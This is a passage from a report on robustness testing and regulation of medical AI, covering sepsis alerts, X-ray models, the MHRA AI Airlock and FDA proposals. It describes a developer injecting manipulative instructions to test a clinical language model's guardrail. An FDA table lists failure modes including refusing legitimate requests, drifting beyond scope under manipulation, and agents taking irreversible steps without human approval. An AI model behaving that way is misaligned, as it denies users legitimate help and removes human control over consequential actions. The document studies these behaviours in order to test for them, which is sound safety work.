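| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who trigger an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that a hospital could not safely copy another hospital's setting. The only hospitals included from Michigan and Oregon were large specialist ones, where more patients develop sepsis after admission. Wong and colleagues suggest that these cases are harder to predict.

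Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count (last row of the table), because the model cannot produce a reliable score that early without one. If those patients count as missed, the alert caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases in advance (0.70 × 0.60), and about 54% of Emory's. The invented rural hospital whose laboratory closes at night would have a similar problem for much longer than an hour.

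Staff would also have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each sepsis case that began within the next 12 hours. But correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. The study did not measure whether this earlier warning reduced deaths.

Epic's own tests of the new version at three sites had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. This time Epic's figures were a fair guide to performance elsewhere. A hospital could not learn from them which threshold to use or how many of its patients would lack an early blood count, but it could work out both from its own old records before going live. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

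### A sepsis model that held up

Duke University built Sepsis Watch, a neural network, on records from 2014 and 2015 and has used it in routine care since 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, ran it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio during 2020 and 2021. The AUC was at least 0.90 at every site, despite the distance from North Carolina, the gap of about five years and the pandemic. (The paper gives several figures for Duke itself, from 0.83 to 0.94, so it is hard to tell whether performance rose or fell.)

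A high AUC did not guarantee that the model would catch most sepsis cases once false alarms were limited. If each site set its threshold so that one alert in five was correct, the model would catch 76% of cases at the largest emergency department but only 27% at a small standalone one, even though the standalone department had the highest AUC of the four, 0.96. Sepsis is probably rarer there, so the department would need a very strict threshold to keep false alarms down. The workload estimates are less certain. With one alert in five correct, the largest department would receive 7 alerts a day in one of the paper's analyses and 29 in another.

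The test of Sepsis Watch may also have been easier than the test of Epic's model. Researchers from Duke helped to run it, using an existing definition of sepsis that combined signs of inflammation, a blood culture order and organ damage. If Duke had trained the model on this definition, the test changed the hospital and the period but not the target, whereas the Michigan test of Epic's model changed the target as well. Still, the result shows that a good model can meet a requirement for external validation before approval, and that the validation can be done on old records with no risk to patients.

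### Hospital markings on X-rays

Medical images can contain clues to which hospital they come from, and a model can use these clues in its predictions. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays from three US sources. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from a hospital system not in their training data. A network could also identify an X-ray's hospital system with more than 99.9% accuracy, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the picture.

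An X-ray's hospital of origin was a strong clue to pneumonia because about 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed the disease, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Given 1,000 X-rays from each, a program that flagged every Mount Sinai image would catch 97% of the pneumonia cases (340 of 350) without examining the lungs. It would also wrongly flag 40% of the patients without pneumonia, and it would be useless at a third hospital.

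Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found a similar problem in 2021 in networks that detected COVID-19 from X-rays. Researchers had often trained them on images of infected patients from one collection and images of other patients from another. The networks learned differences between the collections, such as text at the edge of the image, and did much worse on X-rays from elsewhere.

Developers could have caught these flaws cheaply before approval by testing at an outside hospital. Pooling images from several hospitals and holding back a random share would have missed them, because the same markings would appear in both the training and test images. Stanford researchers later used a cross-site test in their audit of approved devices.

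Some changes in images happen only after a product is in use. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, describe an evaluation of AI for breast cancer screening in which a software update to the mammography equipment tripled the recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests), although the AI model had not changed. A developer could test the model on images processed by existing software versions, but not by versions that haven't been written yet. A clinic that tracked its recall rate would probably notice a threefold rise quickly.

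### The AI Airlock

Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, has tried testing products together with their developers. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers a programme that ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, chosen from 51 applications. The products include a tool that writes consultation notes, another that writes discharge summaries, a weight-loss coach, and software for cancer slides, skin lesions and inherited eye disease.

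The programme used simulated workshops, controlled "virtual" tests and "real-world" tests, which ran on retrospective or synthetic data and did not affect care. Four of the seven products took part only in workshops. The programme report says the other three all had real-world tests, but the developer of one, PANProfiler Colorectal, says in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) that it did none. The developers ran the tests and wrote the case studies themselves.

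The most informative case is TORTUS, which transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to draft the clinical note. Its developer, TORTUS AI, tested two safeguards. The Shell checks the note against the transcript and removes or revises unsupported statements. The Context Guardrail blocks improper instructions, such as a request for a diagnosis, that a user types into a free-text box.

TORTUS AI counted a note as "drifting" if it contained at least one statement that the consultation did not support and that could affect a clinical decision such as diagnosis or prescribing. Another language model classified the notes. For the real-world test, a copy of the software processed real consultations in the background, with each safeguard switched on or off.

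| Safeguards switched on | Drifting notes, virtual test | Drifting notes, real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

In the virtual test, the company put a problematic instruction into every consultation, and the Context Guardrail clearly helped. Real users rarely try to manipulate the software, and only 15% of them typed anything into the box. In real consultations, the guardrail had no statistically significant effect on the share of each note that drifted.

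MHRA stresses this contrast, but the Shell's figures are just as important. With the Shell alone, the average share of drifting text fell from 2.2% to 0.4% in the virtual test and from 2.9% to 1.1% in real consultations. A company that relied on the virtual result would have expected less than half the drift that remained in practice. The virtual consultations were mostly simulated and covered few specialties, which may explain the difference. A background test like this is feasible before approval if a hospital agrees to host it, because clinicians never see the experimental notes.

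The 39% is weaker evidence than MHRA suggests that language models without active safeguards can go beyond their intended use. One passage counted as drift was a statement that the patient had no known asbestos exposure, which nobody had said in the consultation. This invented fact could mislead a doctor about a lung disease, but inventing a fact is different from starting to act as a diagnostic tool. In the virtual test with both safeguards on, only 0.3% of notes had drift related to a diagnosis and 1% had drift related to a prescription. The judge is also a weak point, because MHRA itself concludes from NHS England's work on discharge summaries that a language model is not sufficient as the only check on another one.

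A product can also move beyond its intended use as features are gradually added. Numan, a digital healthcare company, showed workshop participants possible future versions of its weight-loss coach. They were comfortable treating general advice on diet and exercise as non-medical. They were much less sure once the coach explained a patient's own blood results, for example by moving from "low iron" to "iron deficiency", and they did not think a disclaimer would resolve the question. The features were hypothetical, so the workshop identified cases to test but did not measure how often a real coach goes beyond its intended use.

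PANProfiler Colorectal examines microscope slides of bowel tumours and infers whether the cells have a fault in repairing their DNA. On slides from 791 patients in Leeds, its developer Panakeia reported a sensitivity of 97.9%, with a 95% interval of 95.4% to 99.2%. That interval matches a calculation that treats 280 slides as independent. But the patients supplied 2,636 slides, more than three each on average, so the slides are not independent and the true uncertainty is greater. The figures also appear to leave out the 20% of cases in which the software gave no definite answer.

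An update raised the share of definite answers from 54% to 81% but sensitivity only from 95.6% to 96.0%, so a reviewer who looked only at sensitivity would have missed the main difference. Panakeia acknowledges that its Airlock results need checking at other sites with other scanners, which it could do with stored slides.

### Users who check less over time

TORTUS requires clinicians to review each note before it enters the patient's record. In real consultations with both safeguards on, the source material supported about 99% of the text in its notes. Workshop delegates suggested that such reliability might lead users to check less carefully, because they rarely find an error. The MHRA concludes that human review may be inadequate as a fixed safety control. However, nobody in the programme measured whether clinicians checked less over time.

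Clinicians may plausibly catch fewer of the software's errors over time, and the effect could be large. If they catch 90% of serious errors when they first use the software but 50% a year later, five times as many reach patients' records, even though the software is as accurate as before. A robustness test that examines only the software cannot detect this increase.

Delegates proposed monitoring how long clinicians spend on each note and how much they edit. These measures are indirect, because an experienced user may review a note faster without missing more errors. A developer could get better evidence by planting errors in simulated notes and measuring how many the same clinicians catch after one week and after six months. This is feasible before approval, but six months is a long delay, and clinicians may be more careful in a simulation than on a busy ward.

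### How use changes the evidence

TORTUS AI's real-world test showed what users actually type, which no archive of simulated consultations contains. But once staff act on a system's output, they also change the records that researchers later use to judge it.

A sepsis alert can change the records used to measure its accuracy. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, requires a culture, antibiotics and signs of failing organs. An alert might flag 100 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis, and lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for many of the other 80. If ten of these patients have failing organs for another reason, such as heart disease, they now meet the criteria too. The records then show 30 correct alerts, although only 20 patients had sepsis. An early alert may also lead to treatment that prevents organ failure, in which case the records show a false alarm even though the alert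 helped the patient.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. The effect was probably small, because they found that sepsis was about as common after the switch as before it, and all four health systems had already been using the old model's alerts. It could still have favoured the new version in the comparison, because doctors saw only that version's alerts. The definition also misses patients whose sepsis is detected by neither the doctors nor the model. Nobody orders antibiotics for them, so the study counts the absence of an alert as correct.

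Expert labels can also make a good system look bad. Octopath, one of the Airlock products, reportedly found 32% more dividing cells in tumour samples than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra cells were indeed dividing. A test that treated the pathologists' labels as correct would have counted those cells as errors.

In a silent trial, the software calculates scores on live patients but nobody on the ward sees them, so alerts cannot affect the records. Wong and colleagues could not run the two versions silently side by side because the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts for care. A company seeking its first approval does not have this obstacle, so the period before approval is the best time for a silent trial. The company would still need a supervised trial to learn how nurses respond to the alerts.

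The number of hospitals is harder to fix. The four health systems supplied 227,091 encounters, which give a precise estimate for each system but little evidence about a fifth. If an alert works adequately at four hospitals picked at random, the 95% upper limit on the share of hospitals where it would fail is still 53% (1 − 0.05^(1/4)). To bring that limit below 10%, the company would need the alert to work at 29 out of 29 hospitals. Real test sites are rarely a random sample, since they tend to be hospitals with research staff and good data. Testing at 29 sites before any sale would be slow, which is one argument for staged authorisation, where a product reaches more hospitals as the evidence accumulates.

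## What regulators ask for before approval

Statutes and regulations on medical AI are binding. In guidance, regulators explain how they currently interpret the law, but a company may comply in another way. Regulators publish discussion papers only to invite comments. No general rule in the United States, the European Union or Britain specifies which distribution shifts the maker of a sepsis alert must test, or how large a fall in performance is acceptable. The company usually proposes both, and someone else decides whether they are adequate.

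### Three routes to the US market

The FDA groups medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market.

Most moderate-risk devices go through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company needs data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) states that the predicate does not have to contain AI. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, most of them through 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled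 Devices*.

Comparing a new product with an older one can be a weak test of robustness. Suppose an earlier sepsis alert reached the market based on data from two city hospitals. A new alert could meet the equivalence requirement by matching it on similar data, without being tested in rural wards. FDA reviewers can still request more evidence.

De Novo classification is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The FDA creates a new category for the device and attaches "special controls", which bind every later product in that category. In 2018 it authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The special controls require makers to measure how the software's results vary with the user and the camera. They also forbid makers to treat several samples from one patient as independent without good reason. Regulators rarely name a specific shift,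 such as a change of camera, in binding law. However, the FDA set no limit on how much the results may vary.

Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. The company has to provide reasonable assurance that the product is safe and effective in its own right, usually with clinical trials. Few AI products have taken this route.

### Test data, sites and subgroups

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices covers all three routes. In such documents, the word "should" means that something is recommended but not required.

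The FDA wants developers to keep test data away from the people who build the model, and generally to take it from different sites. It considers a single site inadequate for judging whether the data represent the intended patients. It says that at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate", preferably including different kinds of hospital. Three sites would still leave a lot of doubt. If an alert succeeds at three randomly chosen hospitals, the 95% upper limit on the share of hospitals where it would fail is 63% (53% after four). Testing at three sites is mainly useful for exposing a flaw that affects most hospitals.

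Some of the recommendations address problems already seen in sepsis models. Developers may remove incomplete records from their training data, but the FDA asks them to process test data only in ways that match real use. Excluding every patient without blood results from the test data would go against this advice. Developers should also explain how they established the true diagnosis and how uncertain it is. If Epic had submitted its first sepsis model for review under this draft, it would have had to explain why it relied on billing codes.

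The draft lists subgroups for separate analysis: sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site, equipment such as the brand of camera, and the user's skill where relevant. Splitting results by site and equipment is a basic robustness test because it shows how much performance varies with each. As in its 2022 imaging guidance, the FDA asks for statistically adequate numbers of patients only where the company makes a claim about a subgroup. For other subgroups it asks for "reasonable numbers", which could easily mean the 40 sepsis cases that leave a margin of error of 12 percentage points.

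The company also sets the criteria for passing, but the FDA asks it to fix them before the study, justify them clinically, and correct for testing several of them. The FDA also asks it to explain any changes to the protocol during the study and to report any differences between the version tested and the version released, so that reviewers can see whether anyone adjusted the model after looking at the test data. These recommendations would prevent much of the gaming described earlier, provided the company keeps honest records of its attempts.

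In the main section on performance validation, the FDA devotes one sentence to deliberate robustness testing. It recommends that developers assess, as appropriate to the risk, how well the model performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". The FDA does not list those changes there or suggest how severe they should be. A company could add slight noise to its blood pressure readings, report that performance did not change, and say that it had followed the advice. To object, a reviewer would have to know that old monitors and laboratory hours also affect the input data.

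Nearly two years later, the draft is not final. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finalising it as a second-tier goal. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has since made it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, along with a first draft guidance on generative AI. Companies probably follow the existing draft anyway, since it is the best public clue to what reviewers will ask.

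### Decision support that the FDA does not review

Some software never reaches a reviewer. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision support from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns of signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
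- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The exclusion does not cover software that advises patients directly. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA interprets these conditions and adds some leniency. For example, it does not intend to enforce device rules on software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Congress would have to change the law to remove the exclusion, but the FDA can withdraw its leniency by revising the guidance.

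The FDA still reviews the sepsis alert but may not review a long-term cardiovascular risk score, in which case it will see no test of the score. That is defensible if clinicians check the software's reasoning. But while a doctor can confirm that the software used the right blood pressure and a sensible formula, they can't confirm that the formula holds for a population missing from its development data. An external validation could show that, and for software outside FDA review, only the buyer can insist on one.

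### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, fits these rules less easily. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA does not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) identifies one exception, an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025. The two sources may define generative AI devices differently, because UpDoc's product uses a language model for conversation on top of a fixed protocol.

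On 18 August 2026 the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. On its web page for the paper, the agency stresses that the document is not guidance, proposes no policy change and leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal authority for the ideas it discusses. Any formal policy may be some way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later.

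The first idea is to place each function of a product on two axes. One axis is what the function does. At the lowest level, it only gives information, such as a cardiovascular risk score. At the next level, it directs action, such as by strongly advising someone to go to an emergency department. Above that, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the top it acts alone. The other axis is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

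Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device submissions and has long campaigned for several of the paper's ideas, reports the FDA's examples of lower and higher risk. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low-risk, while advice about chest pain or insulin doses is high-risk even though it is only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Telling the user to "talk to your doctor" does not make the advice less directive. The FDA would also consider how a conversation might develop, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions.

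The second idea draws on medical licensing. Examiners test a range of abilities rather than every case a doctor might meet, and then watch the doctor work under supervision. The FDA would likewise begin with "benchmarking", which means many tests without patients, on ten elements chosen to suit the product's use and risk.

| Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Slow escalation, false reassurance, or sending too many people to emergency care |
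| Staying in scope | Drift under manipulation or in long conversations; refusing legitimate requests |
| Uncertainty | False confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical knowledge | Outdated guidelines, missed drug interactions, mistakes in special populations |
| Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Calculation | Wrong doses for weight or kidney function, wrong units, implausible values |
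| Communication | Language the patient can't follow, coercion, encouragement to trust the machine too much |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Different answers after a repeat, a paraphrase, a new order of inputs or a long conversation |
| Subgroup performance | Gaps by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy |
| Acting as an agent | Unsafe plans, unnoticed errors in other software, irreversible steps without human approval |

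Robustness is more prominent here than in the 2025 draft, and the FDA names particular changes to test, but most are changes a tester can make at a keyboard. A system that summarises hospital records might give the same answer to ten paraphrases of a request and still fail on records from a hospital that uses different abbreviations. Benchmarking should use the finished product that patients or clinicians will use, not the underlying language model alone. This is sensible because scores measured through a programming interface do not reliably predict how the chatbot people use will perform.

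Companies would have to set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance. The judges of the answers, whether people or language models, should be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. In its 2025 draft, the FDA asks only that the annotators who label data work without seeing one another's answers, so a company could follow that advice and still choose the whole panel itself. Independence doesn't guarantee correct labels, though, as the disagreement between the two clinicians in the CARE study shows.

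Benchmarks alone may not show how a product performs in care, so the FDA would add "clinical confirmation". Innolitics lists five forms, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Running the product on real inputs from the past, with synthetic ones where data are scarce.
2. Running it in the background on current cases, with its output hidden from staff.
3. Having trained actors play patients.
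4. Having clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. A prospective study, sometimes with random assignment.

Not every product would need the fifth. The best choice depends on which doubt the company has to settle, and a more rigorous method will not necessarily settle it. Past inputs are the cheapest way to test a tool that summarises records at a dozen hospitals. They are nearly useless for testing a chatbot that asks its own questions, because the past patients were answering questions from someone else. Actors can respond to the chatbot, but they play only illnesses that someone has scripted.

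For open-ended answers with no single correct version, the FDA suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a clinical panel or with "a median clinician in practice". The second option is close to a pass mark, but a questionable one, because a product can match the median clinician on average while making errors that no clinician would make. A flaw in a widely sold product can also recur in every hospital that uses it, whereas a poor clinician harms only their own patients. The FDA raises the question of how large these studies should be but does not answer it.

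Covington also notes that the FDA does not specify how much evidence each position on the two axes would require, how those positions relate to the three existing device classes, or which generative AI functions count as devices. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if monitoring afterwards were stronger.

Companies that build on someone else's language model may not know its weaknesses. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, and device makers could cite that information with permission. According to Innolitics, it might include the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare, results by subgroup and a commitment to announce updates. The device maker would still have to prove that its own product works. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose"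 this information.

### What the comments dispute

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce disputes what should be tested. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it objects to general "competency" and wants companies to test the specific tasks in the intended use, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to report where the system is unreliable. The Chamber represents device makers and model developers, who would benefit from narrower tests, but its argument on this point is good. A doctor who passes a broad examination has probably also acquired abilities that the examiners did not test. A language model's abilities can be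 much more uneven, as with the models that reached the right final diagnosis but could not list the possible ones. A general score would then be a poor guide to how well the model performs any one task.

The Chamber also asks for objective criteria and worked examples for the two axes. Without them, two companies could describe similar products differently and face different demands. The Chamber warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the category instead of the risk. Both criticisms seem right, and they apply equally to the existing line between decision support the FDA reviews and decision support it does not.

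The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is less convincing when it argues that software should not count as riskier merely because a patient uses it. It would judge risk by what happens between the output and any clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. That is reasonable for a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment. But many patients will act on a chatbot's advice the same evening, and the FDA is cautious because patients cannot check that advice.

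Another dispute is over who should write the tests. The FDA is considering shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare products directly. The Chamber wants industry and standards bodies to help develop evaluation standards. Companies know best how their products fail, and excluding them would lose that knowledge. But if they help write the tests, someone without a product to sell should hold the final version and keep it secret. Innolitics notes that the FDA recognises several weaknesses in public tests, including the risk that a model may have seen the answers in training.

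Provider groups are more concerned with responsibility. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), they want the FDA to hold developers accountable for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. That is true of the model itself, but less so of its use on a ward, because only the hospital knows details such as when its laboratory closes.

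### European law on robustness

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation applies to medical software, whether or not it contains AI. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from a private certification body, called a notified body. The notified body reviews the company's technical file and clinical evidence, audits its quality system and can refuse the certificate. A company that is refused may apply to another notified body but must disclose the refusal. It has no equally explicit duty to disclose earlier versions of its model that failed internal tests.

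The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Under Article 9, the company must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set in advance and that suit the intended purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If it keeps learning after sale, the company must guard against feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

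Article 9 therefore legally requires acceptance criteria to be fixed in advance, which the FDA only recommends. The sepsis company's 75% and 15% would count as such criteria. The company would have to argue, and the notified body would judge, whether these thresholds suit the purpose and whether they should also hold with old monitors or missing blood results.

Technical standards could supply the missing detail. The European standards organisations write "harmonised" standards at the Commission's request. If the Commission accepts a standard, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. Companies may comply in another way, but then they have to demonstrate compliance themselves. The organisations missed their April 2025 deadline for finishing the AI standards.

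Partly because of that delay, the EU amended the Act in 2026 and moved the start of these duties for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The duties may never apply in this form, because in December 2025 the Commission separately proposed a revision of medical device law that would exempt AI devices from direct application of the Act's high-risk requirements. The revision would also let the Commission add requirements on AI through device law instead. The European Parliament and the Council would both have to accept the proposal. For now, the binding rule is the older requirement in the Medical Device Regulation that software perform reliably and repeatably in line with its intended use.

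### Kidney slides and chest X-rays

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that neither the AI Act nor the planned standards tell a company how to demonstrate robustness. The only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted when they wrote is a general overview of methods for neural networks. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no real system can do. It is also copyrighted and not freely available, so researchers often use their own definitions.

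Tamponi and colleagues would require every claim of robustness to specify which aspect of performance has to stay stable and against which changes. For example, where sepsis is rarer but nothing else differs, the sepsis alert's detection rate stays stable, but a smaller share of its alarms are correct.

They illustrate the point with two published studies that used a common type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. Both studies measured AUC before and after a change.

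The first study used a neural network to look for kidney cancer in microscope slides. The researchers trained it on slides from a US cancer collection and tested it on slides from Aachen, Germany. To assess robustness, they used six kinds of attack, each at three strengths, that make small changes to an image meant to force a wrong answer. They also tried training methods that defend against such attacks.

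In the second study, researchers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China. They tested it on other images from the same hospital and on a US collection. They assessed robustness by how well the network performed on the new population, and did not use attacks.

A company could use the first method to report excellent robustness without knowing whether its product worked in another country, while the second method would not test the product against attacks. A company using either one could plausibly say that it had met Article 15. Tamponi and colleagues say the methods differ because manipulation is a plausible risk where laboratories handle digital slides, while the X-ray network has to work on new patients.

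That explanation is only partly convincing. Slides also differ between hospitals, for example in how laboratories stain the tissue, and a hospital is much more likely to encounter a different stain than to face an attacker. The first team's choices may reflect what its members found interesting more than what the clinic needed. In the X-ray comparison, the Chinese images showed confirmed tuberculosis and the American ones showed features associated with it, so a fall in AUC could come from the change of population, the change of target or both. The examples show that "robustness" can mean almost unrelated tests in similar products, but they do not show that either team chose the right one.

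Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for terms and principles, and more specific standards for each field. Experts would list the changes relevant to each field, their causes and possible remedies. The standards organisations would maintain a public repository of current methods, benchmarks and companies' experiences. The repository could change faster than a formal standard.

In its formal request to the standards organisations, the Commission allows specifications by field and use, and asks for a range of technical options where no single method fits. However, a report from the Commission's own research centre recommends rules for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues think standards can hardly be as general as the centre wants and still be detailed enough to use.

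A list of changes for sepsis alerts would be valuable because a reviewer could ask about missing lactate results without having to think of them first. Such lists will be incomplete for the same reason that lists of hazards are, although Tamponi and colleagues would like them to be exhaustive. If companies can contribute methods, they may contribute the tests their products pass. The repository would be more useful if it recorded failures at new hospitals, with the test that could have predicted each one.

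### British device law and the NHS standards

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under 2002 regulations that implemented older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. For the lowest-risk class, which includes some decision support, the manufacturer declares that its product complies and registers it with the MHRA. Higher-risk products need a certificate from an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body. The regulations contain general duties on safety and performance but nothing specific on AI robustness. The MHRA set up a national commission in 2025 to advise on new rules, and British and American officials have discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

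The NHS in England also requires an explicit safety case, which device law does not. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. The manufacturer decides beforehand what level of risk is acceptable. It then keeps a log of hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, records what it has done about them, and argues that the system is safe in a clinical safety case report. DCB0160 requires the organisation that deploys the system to do the same for its own setting. The standards apply whether or not the software counts as a medical device, so they also cover some products that no device regulator examines.

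This division of work makes sense for the sepsis alert because a manufacturer cannot know every laboratory's working hours. The rural hospital's safety officer can enter "no blood results between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m." in the hazard log, ask the manufacturer how the alert behaves without those results, and advise against using it if the answer is poor. But a small hospital may have neither the data nor the staff to check the answer. Neither standard specifies which shifts to test, and no outside body has to certify the result, so a hospital can formally comply even if it accepts a report with little evidence.

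### Cars and aircraft

Rules for automated driving are more specific about the conditions of use. A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the manufacturer to define the vehicle's operational design domain and to show that the vehicle is safe throughout that domain and responds safely when it reaches the edge. A national approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety argument, arranges track and road tests, and can refuse approval. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must also show that the simulator is credible. No comparable general rule exists for the simulated changes that developers make to medical data.

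The regulation includes an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to support that figure with road tests alone. Manufacturers therefore have to combine road tests with simulated scenarios and an argument that these are enough.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties authorisation to particular locations and circumstances, and sets the aim that automated vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and do not need federal approval. California requires a permit, and companies applying for one must state their vehicles' operational design domain.

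Aviation authorities set the strictest targets. A failure that could destroy a large airliner must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means less than once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can run the billions of test hours needed to show this, so manufacturers rely on redundant systems, analysis of how each part can fail, and strict control of software development, all of which the authority reviews. Machine learning fits this approach poorly because nobody can trace each of a neural network's decisions to a written requirement. The EU's aviation safety agency has adopted the operational design domain in its machine learning guidance, so applicants must state where the training data apply.

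Medicine could borrow this idea more easily than the numerical targets. An intended use such as "adult inpatients on general wards" describes the patients and the place but leaves out the equipment and routines a model depends on. The sepsis company could add that the hospital must have lactate results within two hours, day or night, and must use blood pressure monitors from a tested list. A hospital can check both conditions before it buys the model. A regulator could also ask for robustness tests up to those limits.

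### Who makes the decisions

The table shows how each system divides the main decisions about robustness. "Company" includes any contractor that it pays.

| System and legal force | Who sets the shifts | Who sets the pass mark | Who runs the test | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device review: binding law, with detail mostly in guidance | Company, unless special controls name them | Company, subject to FDA review | Company | FDA |
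| US decision support outside FDA review | Company, or a buyer who asks | Company or buyer | Company or buyer | Buyer |
| US ideas for generative AI: discussion only | FDA outlines ten elements and the company tests those that apply | Company, in advance | Company, with independent judges | FDA |
| EU device law, and the AI Act's duties from August 2028 unless the exemption passes: binding | Company, with help from standards | Company, in advance under the AI Act | Company | Notified body |
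| British device law: binding | Company | Company | Company | Approved body, except for the lowest-risk class |
| NHS standards in England: a duty to "have regard" | Manufacturer, then the deploying organisation | Each for its own safety case | Each for its own safety case | Deploying organisation |
| EU rules on fully automated vehicles: binding | Manufacturer defines the domain; the authority can choose test scenarios | Manufacturer, with an indicative target in the regulation | Manufacturer and the authority's testers | National approval authority |
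| Certification of large aircraft: binding | Authority and manufacturer | Authority | Manufacturer, under the authority's oversight | Aviation authority |

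## What approval records and recalls show

Companies choose most of their own robustness tests, so past approvals are the best guide to what they test in practice. The full submissions are confidential. For most AI devices, the FDA publishes only a short summary written by the company, but the agency itself writes a longer one for De Novo devices.

If a summary doesn't mention a robustness test, the company may never have run one, or may have run one and left it out. Even a robust alert may not benefit patients. It could work equally well in 50 hospitals without saving anyone, because the nurses already knew which patients were ill. Reviews of the public record tend to treat a missing test, an unpublished test and a missing trial of patient benefit as the same gap, although each needs a different remedy.

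### What the summaries leave out

In *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe an audit they published in 2021 of the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA approved between January 2015 and December 2020. For 126 of the devices, the companies reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the device was deployed. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study.

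The summaries for 93 devices reported no testing at more than one site. Of these, 89 did not give the number of sites and four listed a single site. The summaries for 59 devices omitted the number of patients, and the median among the rest was 300. Only 17 summaries included results for demographic groups.

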